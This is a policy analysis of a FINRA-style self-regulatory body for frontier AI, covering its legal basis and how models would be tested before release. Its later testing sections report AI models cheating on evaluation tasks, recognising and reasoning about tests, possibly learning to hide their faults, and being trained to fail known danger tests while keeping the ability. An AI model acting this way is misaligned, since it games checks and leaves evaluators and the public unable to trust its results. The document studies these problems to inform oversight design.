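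The SEC's deadlines don't cover the time FINRA takes to prepare a filing. The appeals court ruled on expedited expulsions in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* in November 2024, but FINRA didn't file a rule change to comply until 2 June 2025, more than six months later, as Cahill's *Supreme Court Declines to Review Alpine Securities Challenge* (2025) reports. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that same day, so FINRA may have been waiting for the outcome. FINRA then asked for the change to be expedited, according to Shumaker's *The Supreme Court Declines to Address Challenges to FINRA Enforcement Proceedings*.

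### Who can rewrite a rule

FINRA proposes nearly all of its own rules, but Section 19(c) allows the SEC to "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of any SRO it supervises, as long as it publishes the change, gives reasons and allows comments. FINRA knows that the SEC has this power, although the SEC rarely uses it.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has less power over NERC, the electricity grid's SRO. It can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to propose one on a specific matter, but it can't write the standard itself. If FERC thinks a standard for protecting power stations from hackers ignores the remote connections suppliers use, it can order NERC to cover them. NERC then drafts new text and puts it to an industry vote. If the result is still too weak, FERC has to send it back again.

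Section 215 of the Federal Power Act lets FERC take action against NERC to enforce its orders, so Thomas's claim that FERC can't impose consequences for an inadequate response is too strong. But FERC can't write the missing text itself, and the old standard stays in force in the meantime.

An AI supervisor would need the SEC's power most when the SRO's members would prefer no rule. Thomas warns that an SRO under no pressure would have an incentive to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop. He proposes letting the supervisor request a rule on a given topic by a fixed deadline and impose its own if the SRO's response is inadequate.

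A supervisor with that power could abuse it, for example by rewriting a test to punish a company the president disliked. Thomas would confine its edits to the subjects that Congress had assigned to the SRO, require public comment on its requests and stated reasons for its rules, and let courts settle disputes. These limits would make abuse harder, but a developer might spend months in court before it could get an improper edit overturned.

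### Whether the process is fast enough for AI

Hassabis wants the tests for frontier models updated every quarter. If each update needed approval under the SEC's timetable, the supervisor could take 240 days to decide on the first, and two more would be due by then. Even approval in 45 days would take up half the quarter.

AI can change a great deal in 240 days. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI on puzzle games that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score was about 0.5% when it came out in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September under the foundation's standard conditions.

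Suppose an AI SRO had published a proposed rule on 31 March that required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 10% on ARC-AGI-3. The supervisor could have waited until 26 November to decide. By then at least two models would have passed the threshold, and no developer would have had to add the safeguards. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure danger, and scores on a biology test might rise more slowly, but an SRO can't know in advance which scores will rise quickly.

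A model's score also depends on the conditions of the test. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% when it could use features that OpenAI had designed to help it manage long tasks. A rule that named the test and the threshold but not the permitted tools would leave the result open to dispute, yet a list of permitted tools would soon be out of date.

An SRO would probably write rules faster than a federal agency, which faces no general deadline for its own rules and commonly takes more than a year to finish a contested one. But an SRO can still take far longer than the few months Thomas has in mind. The restricted-firm rule did, and most of that time passed before the SEC's deadlines began to run.

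### Approving a method and leaving the tests to staff

The supervisor could instead approve a method for testing and let the SRO's staff change individual tests without a new filing. The method would specify the dangers to test for, how staff choose tasks, how many attempts a model gets, what tools it may use and how testers set the threshold. If a task leaked onto the internet, staff could then replace it within days.

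FINRA already does this with its licensing exams. It files an outline of each exam's content with the SEC, and FINRA staff write and replace the questions. The arrangement works because a new question on the same topic seldom changes who passes, but a new set of tasks for an AI model could easily change the result.

Suppose the approved method requires extra safeguards if a model completes more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks, each of which would take a specialist a day. A model scores 18% on the old tasks and 23% on the replacements. The model hasn't changed, but the staff's choice of tasks now keeps it off the market. To prevent this, staff could run several older models on both sets. If the older models score five points higher on the new tasks, staff would raise the threshold for that set to 25%. The method would have to contain the formula for this adjustment, so that staff don't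 choose the new threshold themselves.

If an SRO changes its tests, a court might treat the change as a new rule that no government body has approved. Under the SEC's regulations, an SRO must file a new policy or practice unless an existing rule reasonably and fairly implies it. By that standard, an SRO could probably replace a task with another of the same kind without filing, but would probably have to file a new category of test, such as one for whether a model deceives users.

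Staff could reduce the risk by sending each change to the supervisor ten days before using it, so that the supervisor could stop it. The law could also delay the consequences of a failed test until the supervisor had reviewed the result. The Cato Institute warns that such safeguards tend to remove the speed that was the reason for having an SRO. It argues that the SEC has determined more and more of what SROs do since 1975, when Congress expanded the SEC's control over rules and discipline after self-regulation had fallen short.

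That history is a reason for caution, but the burden depends on what the supervisor has to review. If the SRO tested 20 models a year and a quarter of them failed, the supervisor would have five failures to review. Approving every change to every test would take far more work. The Cato Institute itself suggests fixed deadlines for agency review, and says Congress could decide whether developers may release a model with temporary safeguards while they appeal.

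### Choosing a supervisor

Congress need not choose the SEC, since other agencies already supervise SROs. The National Futures Association answers to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, NERC to FERC, and the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

| Candidate | Expertise in AI | Security clearances | Experience with SROs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Very little on model safety | Lacks the clearances and facilities for cyber and biological tests | More than any other agency |
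| Commerce, with CAISI | CAISI already tests frontier models | Some, but CAISI needs secure access to classified computers | None comparable |
| Energy | Strong in the national laboratories | Extensive, because of its nuclear weapons work | FERC, an independent commission within the department, supervises NERC |
| Treasury | Little | Has an intelligence office, but no facilities for testing models | None comparable, though one of its bureaus supervises national banks |
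| New agency | Depends on whom it can hire or take from CAISI | Would have to build them up | None |

Thomas rejects the Energy Department because it lacks a regulatory culture and would see every question in terms of energy. The second reason seems weak, since the department's laboratories also work on biology, computing and nuclear weapons. He thinks a new agency would be the cleanest choice but the hardest to get through Congress, and could take years to set up. Committees made up of several agencies have been cumbersome in finance.

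Thomas prefers to split CAISI. The part that tests models before release and coordinates with other agencies would become the supervisor, still within the Commerce Department. The part that develops standards would stay in NIST, which has never been a regulator. Commerce traditionally promotes industry, but Thomas argues that any supervisor's approach will now depend on the party in power, wherever Congress puts it.

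CAISI would need to be much stronger first. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it properly, and let it hire as flexibly as the office that ran the government's semiconductor subsidies. It also proposes that CAISI's director report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet member. OpenAI proposes a smaller role for CAISI than Thomas does. CAISI would test the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but it could not block a release, and if it did not finish in time, the developer could release the model anyway.

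Even with better pay, CAISI's staff would earn much less than engineers whom an SRO paid $1 million a year, so CAISI would be checking the work of people it could not afford to hire. It would help that CAISI could rerun a few of the SRO's evaluations and compare the results. A supervisor under the SEC would have to borrow most of its testers from elsewhere to do this.

The Cato Institute proposes several private evaluation bodies, each supervised by an agency that knows the danger in question. One for hacking might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biology to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would define which models count as frontier and set common minimum standards. This suits specialised models, but a general model can both write malicious code and explain how to grow a virus. Its developer would face several bodies with different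 timetables, and would have to wait for the slowest before releasing the model.

### The coal cases and the need for a final say

The US Constitution limits how much power Congress can give an SRO. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may not exercise government power unless an agency keeps the final say. The basic rule comes from two disputes about coal in the 1930s.

The Bituminous Coal Conservation Act of 1935 let large coal producers and miners' representatives set maximum working hours for the entire industry. The limits bound everyone once the producers of more than two thirds of the country's coal and the representatives of more than half its miners agreed to them. James Carter, a shareholder in the Carter Coal Company, sued to stop the company from complying. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down the arrangement, calling it "legislative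 delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to private people whose interests might conflict with those of the companies they bound. Courts still cite the decision for this point.

Congress tried again in 1937 with a law under which boards of coal producers would propose minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. An Arkansas mining company challenged the law. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld it because the boards worked under the commission, which set the prices. This decision is the legal foundation for SROs.

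In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a scheme in which telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers. A private company runs the fund and estimates how much it needs, but the Federal Communications Commission decides what the telephone companies must pay. An AI SRO that recommends tests to a supervisor would fit this precedent well, but one that decides for itself which models developers may release would not.

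### The horse-racing cases

In 2020 Congress gave a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the job of writing and enforcing national rules for thoroughbred racing. Horse owners and trainers sued in Texas. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the law down in 2022 because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had too little control over the Authority's rules. The FTC could reject a rule that conflicted with the statute, but not one it thought unwise.

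Congress responded by giving the FTC power to abrogate, add to or modify the rules, much like the SEC's power over FINRA. In a 2024 opinion by Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan, the court accepted that this had fixed the constitutional problem with the rulemaking, but it struck down the Authority's enforcement powers, which it had not considered before. The Supreme Court told the court to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*.

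The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) concluded on 11 June that the new decision changed nothing, and reissued its ruling. The Racing Biz's *Fifth Circuit strikes down HISA* reports that the court objected to the Authority's power to investigate, issue subpoenas, conduct searches, levy fines and seek injunctions. The FTC could review these actions only afterwards.

The Sixth Circuit, which covers four states including Kentucky, had reached the opposite result in December 2025. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that the Authority "yields to FTC supervision and lacks the final say", according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). The two courts, judging the same statute, disagreed about whether a government agency has the final say if it can reverse a penalty but does not control the investigation that leads to it.

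Disagreements like this often bring a case to the Supreme Court, and FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) expected this one to return there. Until the Court settles it, an AI SRO modelled on the racing law would be vulnerable to constitutional challenge in Texas. FINRA is in a stronger position because the SEC can bring its own cases against brokers, relieve FINRA of its enforcement duties and remove its directors for cause. Partly for this reason, Thomas wants an AI supervisor to have the power to enforce the rules directly.

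### The challenge to FINRA

Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, brought the most important recent challenge to FINRA. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* describes the background. In March 2022, a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money and charged unfair prices. It ordered the firm to stop and to pay over $2.3 million in restitution. A year later, FINRA concluded that Alpine had broken that order more than 35,000 times by charging over $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions, and began an expedited proceeding to expel it.

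Alpine argued that FINRA's structure was unconstitutional. In November 2024 the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia ruled, two to one, on a small part of that argument. It held that expelling a firm before the SEC reviewed its case would cause harm that no later victory could repair, since the firm might already be out of business, and would probably violate the private nondelegation doctrine. FINRA could continue the proceeding, but could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) explains that the court left the larger questions about FINRA's structure open.

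The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025. The Trump administration had opposed the appeal, arguing that the case was unsuitable for deciding whether FINRA's officers need a presidential appointment. *Supreme Court Declines To Hear Constitutional Challenge To FINRA’s Enforcement Powers*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, infers that the administration is waiting for a better case. If that is right, it would be awkward for an administration that had considered an SRO of its own.

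Alpine's case then went back to the trial court, where Judge Beryl Howell dismissed it on 23 April 2026. She held that FINRA is a private body, so the president need not appoint its officers, and that the delegation was lawful because FINRA is subordinate to the SEC in every respect. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reports that the firm planned to appeal again.

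An AI SRO would face the same problem FINRA faced over expulsions. A developer whose model fails a test may lose its lead in the market before anyone can review the result. FINRA's expedited expulsions now wait for review, but waiting could be dangerous if a model is already on sale. In an emergency, the supervisor rather than the SRO should issue the order. Before release, the delay harms the developer, so the review must have a short deadline.

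### Appointments, juries and removal

Courts decide in nondelegation cases whether the government controls a private body closely enough, and in other cases whether the body is really part of the government. If an AI SRO were part of the government, the president, a court or the head of a department would have to appoint its important officials, and the Bill of Rights would protect the companies it investigates.

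In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), an accounting firm challenged the board that inspects auditors. The SEC appointed the board's members and could remove them only for good cause, and the Supreme Court assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for good cause too. The Court struck down this double protection by five votes to four, but let the board continue with members whom the SEC could remove at will. Both sides agreed that the PCAOB was part of the government for constitutional purposes. The Court distinguished it from private SROs because the government had created it and appointed its members.

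This matters for Thomas's board because Congress might name its first independent governors. Under *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), a corporation is part of the government if Congress creates it by special law to serve public goals and the government keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. Naming governors once would probably not meet that test, though letting the supervisor fill vacant seats would come closer. If a court treated the SRO as part of the government, Congress could not name any of its officers, and the rule that only the board can remove a governor would also be invalid.

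It would be safer for the developers to found the organisation themselves and register it with the supervisor, as the securities dealers did with the NASD. Thomas's original plan to recognise the Frontier Model Forum has this advantage. FINRA's *Brief in Opposition* (2025), filed in the Supreme Court, says that FINRA carries on "a centuries-old tradition of securities self-regulation". An AI SRO would have no such tradition, so its private origins would matter more.

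The SEC used its own in-house judge to impose a $300,000 penalty for fraud on George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury trial in federal court because the case resembled an ordinary fraud lawsuit. People accused by FINRA now make the same argument, including one who demanded a jury in FINRA's *OHO Order 26-13* (2026).

No court has yet settled whether *Jarkesy* applies to FINRA. Howell ruled that Alpine must take its claim straight to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). In *Black v. SEC* (2026), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina dismissed a similar claim for the same kind of reason. FINRA had opened its case against the broker Frank Black in 2015 and barred him for life. The SEC took more than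 four years to lift the bar, and in March 2026 the constitutional questions were still pending before a federal appeals court.

*Jarkesy* may pose less of a risk to an AI SRO than to FINRA. The decision did not overrule *Atlas Roofing* (1977), in which the Court let an agency fine employers, without a jury trial, for breaking workplace safety rules. A fine for releasing a model before its tests were complete looks more like a workplace safety fine than a penalty for fraud. A fine for lying about test results would be closer to a fraud penalty, but the supervisor could take such cases to an ordinary court.

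The latest decision, *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), concerns the president's power to remove officials. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC, although the law allowed removal only for cause. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* reports that the Court voted 6–3 to uphold his power to dismiss her and overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected independent commissions. In *Trump v. Cook*, the Court treated the Federal Reserve as a special case and let Governor Lisa Cook keep her post while her lawsuit continues.

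Thomas sees *Slaughter* as a reason to prefer an SRO, but the decision also limits how independent of the president an SRO can be. The president controls the supervisor, and the private nondelegation doctrine requires the supervisor to have the final say, so a president who can't dismiss the SRO's governors can still have the supervisor reject their rules or reverse their decisions. The governors could resist only by publicising the interference and forcing the supervisor to defend its reasons in court.

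### The Washington Legal Foundation's objection

Some lawyers think that independence is the main problem with SROs. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm and policy centre that promotes free markets, filed a brief in July supporting William Kielczewski, who is challenging a FINRA penalty in the appeals court for the District of Columbia. The foundation argues that FINRA is effectively a government agency because it enforces federal law on Congress's orders, the SEC can change any of its rules, and it can end a broker's career. The foundation says FINRA's officers therefore exercise executive power, although neither the president nor any department head appointed them.

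In its brief, the foundation describes a hypothetical in which Congress turns the FTC into a private "Federal Trade Corporation". Any business trading across state lines would have to register with the corporation and obey its rules, under some review by the Commerce Department. The foundation asks what would stop Congress from rebuilding every independent agency this way to escape *Slaughter* if FINRA is constitutional.

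Morgan (2026), who was counsel on the brief, applies the argument to AI in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*. He thinks there can't be a FINRA for AI because FINRA itself is unconstitutional. He concedes that some compromise between government and industry might be good policy, though he doubts it. Either way, he says, the Constitution prohibits this one.

Thomas published his design a week before Morgan's article, so it isn't a direct reply. To address the nondelegation problem, he would have the supervisor approve every rule, hear appeals and enforce the rules alongside the SRO. This would not satisfy Morgan, whose objection is about who exercises the power. Giving the supervisor these powers could even strengthen Morgan's case, because the foundation cites the SEC's control over FINRA's rules as evidence that FINRA belongs to the government, while FINRA's defenders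 cite the same control as proof that the delegation is lawful.

An SRO is still compatible with both positions under the law as Howell applied it, because a body can be both private and closely supervised. She looked at who created FINRA and who chooses its leaders to decide whether it was private, and at the SEC's control to decide whether the delegation was lawful. For Morgan's view to prevail, a higher court would have to change direction, since no appeals court has struck FINRA down on these grounds. That could happen. Justin Walker, one of the three judges in the 2024 *Alpine* ruling, wrote that FINRA's hearing officers are "near carbon copies" of SEC judges whom the Supreme Court has already classed as government officers.

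The imagined Federal Trade Corporation is the foundation's best argument, because SRO supporters need to explain how far the model can extend. The coal cases partly answer that question by allowing a private body to advise and do the day-to-day work only if an official who answers to the president can make the decision. If Congress applied that rule strictly, an agency would gain little independence from the president by becoming a corporation. Strict application would also take away some of the independence that Thomas hopes an AI SRO would have.

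### What a statute would need

Congress can't remove all of the legal risk while these cases are undecided, but it can draft a statute that would survive most of the likely rulings. Each precaution means giving up some speed, money or independence.

| Provision | Legal problem it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor approves every rule on its merits and can amend it | *Carter Coal*; the Fifth Circuit's 2022 racing decision | Slower rules, and an opening for political edits |
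| The supervisor approves each test method and gets notice of later changes | Staff setting binding rules without approval | A few days' delay for each new test |
| The supervisor can investigate, take over cases and impose penalties itself | The Fifth Circuit's 2024 and 2026 racing decisions | A second enforcement staff |
| A blocked release or expulsion waits for the supervisor to review it afresh, by a fixed deadline | *Alpine* | Delay, and a need for emergency orders from the supervisor |
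| Penalties for fraud go to a federal court with a jury | *Jarkesy* | Longer and more expensive cases |
| The president appoints the supervisor's head, with Senate approval, and can dismiss that person at will | *Slaughter* and the Constitution's rules on appointments | Political control of the final decision |
| Developers found the SRO, and the government does not appoint its governors | *Free Enterprise Fund* and *Lebron* | Fewer safeguards against capture when a seat stays empty |
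| The supervisor takes over any function that a court removes from the SRO | A ruling that strikes down only part of the law | Reserve funding and staff |

The provision on governors conflicts most with good design, because letting the supervisor fill empty seats would help stop industry governors from blocking strict candidates. Congress could avoid this conflict by letting a private panel of universities and professional bodies fill any seat that had been empty for six months, so that neither the members nor the government would make the choice.

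The supervisor's power to take over is worth including even if the rest of the scheme is sound. Thornton (2026) reports in *For Second Time in Two Years, Fifth Circuit Rules HISA Enforcement Provisions* that the racing Authority kept its rulemaking power but lost its enforcement powers. An AI SRO in that position could publish safety standards but not enforce them. The supervisor would need money and staff to act at once, since a developer could release several models while Congress debated amending the law.

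Congress could also send all challenges to one appeals court, as the Cato Institute suggests for decisions that exclude a company from the market. Developers could not then choose the Fifth Circuit for its horseracing decisions, and two courts could not rule in opposite ways on the same test. The D.C. Circuit would be the obvious choice because it hears many cases about federal agencies, but Kielczewski's challenge is pending there. If he wins on the foundation's argument, Congress would have to turn an AI SRO into a government agency or limit it to giving advice.

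## Testing a model before and after release

If an AI SRO delays a model's release, the SRO's supervisor has to judge whether the test results justify the delay, so the SRO needs a testing procedure that both the supervisor and the developer can follow. Hassabis's essay comes closest to describing one, with a time limit and a list of dangers to test for, but it says little about what happens between submission and release.

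### A 30-day review, step by step

Suppose a developer submits a new model 30 days before its planned release. The table shows one way to fit a review into that time. The days in the table are only illustrative, because Hassabis sets no timetable within the 30 days.

| Days | Step | What Hassabis specifies | What he leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer submits the model | Submission up to 30 days before release | Which version, with or without its safeguards, and what information comes with it |
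| 2–3 | SRO arranges secure access | Nothing | Whether the model runs on the developer's computers or the SRO's |
| 4–16 | Testers run the evaluations | Cyber and biological threats, deception, and attempts to get past guardrails | Number of attempts, permitted tools and thresholds |
| 17–18 | SRO reports its findings | Nothing | Who sees them, and whether the developer can dispute them |
| 19–24 | Developer fixes the faults | Nothing | What counts as an adequate fix |
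| 25–28 | Testers check the fixes | Nothing | Whether to repeat every test or only the failed ones |
| 29–30 | SRO decides | Eventually, a model must pass before it goes on sale in the United States | The pass mark, and what happens if the SRO runs late |
| After release | SRO and developer deal with new problems | Developers help to fix critical vulnerabilities | Who looks for them, and when a changed model needs another review |

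The words "up to" would let a developer submit a model five days before release and still comply, so a compulsory scheme would need a minimum period.

This timetable is tightest for fixes. A developer probably needs only a few days to add a filter that blocks questions about pathogens. Retraining the model to remove the knowledge may take weeks, and testers would then have to repeat all the tests, since retraining that fixes one fault can cause another. A filter needs less retesting, but it works only while the developer controls access to the model.

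Thirty days may be enough to test a modest upgrade to a model the SRO already knows, but it is probably too short for a model that fails its first tests. The SRO could make 30 days the deadline for a first verdict and set a separate deadline for checking fixes once the developer submits them.

The federal government already runs a voluntary review of similar length under Trump's June order. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a framework for testing hacking abilities, which covers only part of Hassabis's list. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) reports that the criteria are confidential and that neither the government nor the developers have to publish results or disclose who took part. Altman said OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive". But the order doesn't let the government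 approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026), so the review doesn't require officials to decide what counts as a failure.

A verdict can also go out of date quickly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that a model's behaviour depends on the filters, tools and memory that the developer builds around it. If the SRO clears a model that can't browse the web, and the developer adds browsing a month later, customers are using a system the SRO never tested. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would also compare statistical patterns in the outputs of the tested model and the model on sale, to confirm that the two models are the same.

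### Google's annual audits

Google would start with annual procedural audits by established audit firms and leave substantive audits until later. Each developer's safety framework would have to set risk thresholds and corresponding safeguards, and explain how the developer protects unreleased weights and handles serious incidents. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would attest to the SRO that it had complied with its framework.

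Suppose a framework requires outside biologists to test every new model. A procedural auditor will notice if there is no contract with any biologists and no report from them. But if the biologists used weak tests, the auditor may still find every document in order.

| Problem | Annual procedural audit | Substantive test of the model |
|---|---|---|
| The developer skipped a test that its framework requires | Detects it from the records | Doesn't look for it |
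| The developer set its danger threshold too high | Misses it | Detects it if the SRO sets its own threshold |
| The model has a dangerous ability that the developer missed | Misses it | Detects it if the testers try hard enough |
| The developer protects its weights badly | Detects it if the documents are accurate | Misses it |
| The developer weakened a safeguard after release | May detect it months later | Misses it without a retest |

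Timing is another weakness of the annual audit. If auditors come every January and a developer releases a model in February, nobody outside the company checks the February attestation until the following January, when the developer may already have replaced the model.

Google also wants auditors to work from predefined, standardised sets of documents. This protects trade secrets and makes audits easier to compare, but an auditor who sees only a fixed list of documents can't follow up a suspicion. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and change the scope of an audit if they find something worrying.

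Developers could correct faults before the auditor finalised the report, which would give them a reason to act quickly. Brundage and colleagues also expect companies to fix problems before auditors publish. But if the final report described only the corrected version, the SRO wouldn't find out that a developer had needed the same correction three years in a row. The report should record both the original fault and the fix.

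The auditor would send the final report only to the SRO. By contrast, the Long-Term Stock Exchange, itself an SRO under securities law, has filed draft rules with the SEC that would require public reporting and an annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). An exchange's standards normally bind only the companies that list on it, so a developer could avoid these rules by listing elsewhere.

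The White House accord of September 2026 is looser than either. Its signatories agreed to use an outside auditor or evaluator, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that the companies do not have to publish the results.

Google wants to start with procedure mainly because the industry has not agreed on what a good test result looks like, as its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, explains on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026). The lack of agreement is a good reason not to set a pass mark yet, but a weak reason to delay testing. An SRO could test models from its first year without blocking any of them, and use the results to learn which tests are reliable.

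### Why the measurements are unsettled

Brokerages have to hold a minimum amount of net capital, which is roughly the assets they could sell quickly minus what they owe. FINRA's inspectors can recalculate the figure from a firm's books. Some judgement is involved, but two competent inspectors should arrive at nearly the same number. Testers of frontier AI can't count on such close agreement, even when they work from the same data.

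In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than it had from any public model tested with the same basic set-up, and the estimate depended on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
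|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

Suppose an SRO required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. The requirement would not have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's standard method, but would have under the other two. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the general trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. An SRO that had to defend a decision in court would want evidence that didn't come from the developer.

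The tasks can be faulty too. SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of whether a model could fix bugs in real software. Experts had reviewed 1,699 problems for it and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed. The review found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, at least 16% of the full set. Many of the automatic checks rejected correct answers, for example because a model hadn't guessed the name that the original programmer gave to a piece of code.

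OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent check of the whole set and estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. These figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI also counted tasks that were too easy to pass. Even so, developers had been reporting scores on a test with a large share of faulty tasks.

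Such faults could easily hide a dangerous capability. Suppose the SRO sets a limit of 20% on a set of hacking tasks, and a model can solve 28% of the properly designed ones. If three tasks in ten reject every answer, the model will score 0.7 × 28%, or 19.6%, and pass. Checks that accept incomplete answers raise the score instead, and may hold back a harmless model. OpenAI needed five engineers for each suspect task to find these faults, so an SRO would have to budget for checking its tests as well as running them.

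#### Training to the test

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include published test questions and their answers. The models OpenAI examined, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce details of some SWE-bench Verified problems or their official solutions. Their scores thus partly reflected material in their training data. A developer can also raise a model's score on purpose by training it on tasks that closely resemble the test.

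A model that has seen the answers to a coding benchmark looks better than it is. On a test of dangerous abilities, a developer would want a low score, and could train the model to refuse or fail known test questions without removing the underlying ability. Someone who phrased a request differently might still get help.

Held-out tests, which the SRO keeps secret from developers, reduce both problems. Hassabis proposes a body that would develop its first tests in consultation with developers, and he expects it to write its own held-out tests once it has the expertise. The early tests would therefore be the easiest to train for. An SRO could avoid this by consulting developers only about which kinds of danger to test for, and writing the tasks itself.

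If a model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can record every question, so secret tasks don't stay secret for long. The SRO would need a contract that forbids recording, its own computers to run the model on, or a steady supply of new tasks. In July 2026, NIST started a testing programme that uses withheld data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. An SRO could study this programme as a public example.

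#### Drawing out a model's full ability

The result of a test can depend on the number of attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in every 200 attempts. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.995^10, or about 5%. In a thousand attempts, it is over 99%. An SRO that stopped after ten would usually conclude that the model couldn't do the task, but a criminal could make many more attempts.

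If a model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An SRO should therefore report how many attempts it made and which success rates it could rule out, instead of saying that a model "cannot" do something. This calculation also assumes that the success rate stays the same, but customers may find ways to raise it after release.

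#### Models that notice the test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. METR saw substantial signs that GPT-5.6 Sol was aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. This makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring, although it doesn't show that the model would have behaved worse elsewhere.

Testers can look for clues in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Hassabis wants developers to keep this reasoning readable. METR gave OpenAI credit for not training the model to make its reasoning look good, since such training could teach it to hide its intentions.

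METR was somewhat reassured that this model's bad habits were fairly obvious and that OpenAI had found and reported them. A later model with fewer visible faults might be safer, or might have learned to hide them. METR thinks a traditional pre-release evaluation can't show which is true, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### What evaluators need to see

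Evaluators with "black-box" access can send a model requests and read its answers, sometimes along with its reasoning. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. With "white-box" access, evaluators can examine those workings fully and train the model further. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, and grey-box access for a model with significantly greater abilities. They suggest white-box access for cases such as release decisions that depend on the results.

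An AI SRO with the power to block models would make such decisions, so it should be able to demand white-box access. The extra training is particularly useful for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can retrain it to remove its refusals. A test that leaves the refusals in place measures how well they work at release, but not what the model could do once someone had removed them.

Most outside evaluators have had far less access than this. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and Britain's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators also often lack basic information, such as what the developer's own tests found. A full 30-day review, with about 21 working days, would be among the longest evaluation periods that Charnock and colleagues describe.

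Brundage and colleagues are more demanding, and divide audits into four levels of assurance. The first is a check of one system, normally over a few weeks, using some non-public information from the company. The second takes months and adds staff interviews, internal records and a review of the company's practices as a whole. The third continues for years, and at the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet has the technical means for either. They propose the second level as the near-term goal for leading developers.

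A 30-day review of a single model would reach only the first level. An SRO could do better than a contractor hired for each job, because its relationship with members continues between releases. It could interview staff and study records throughout the year, then use the 30 days for tests that need the finished model. This would combine Google's audits with Hassabis's review, but it would require a much closer presence inside each company than either proposal describes.

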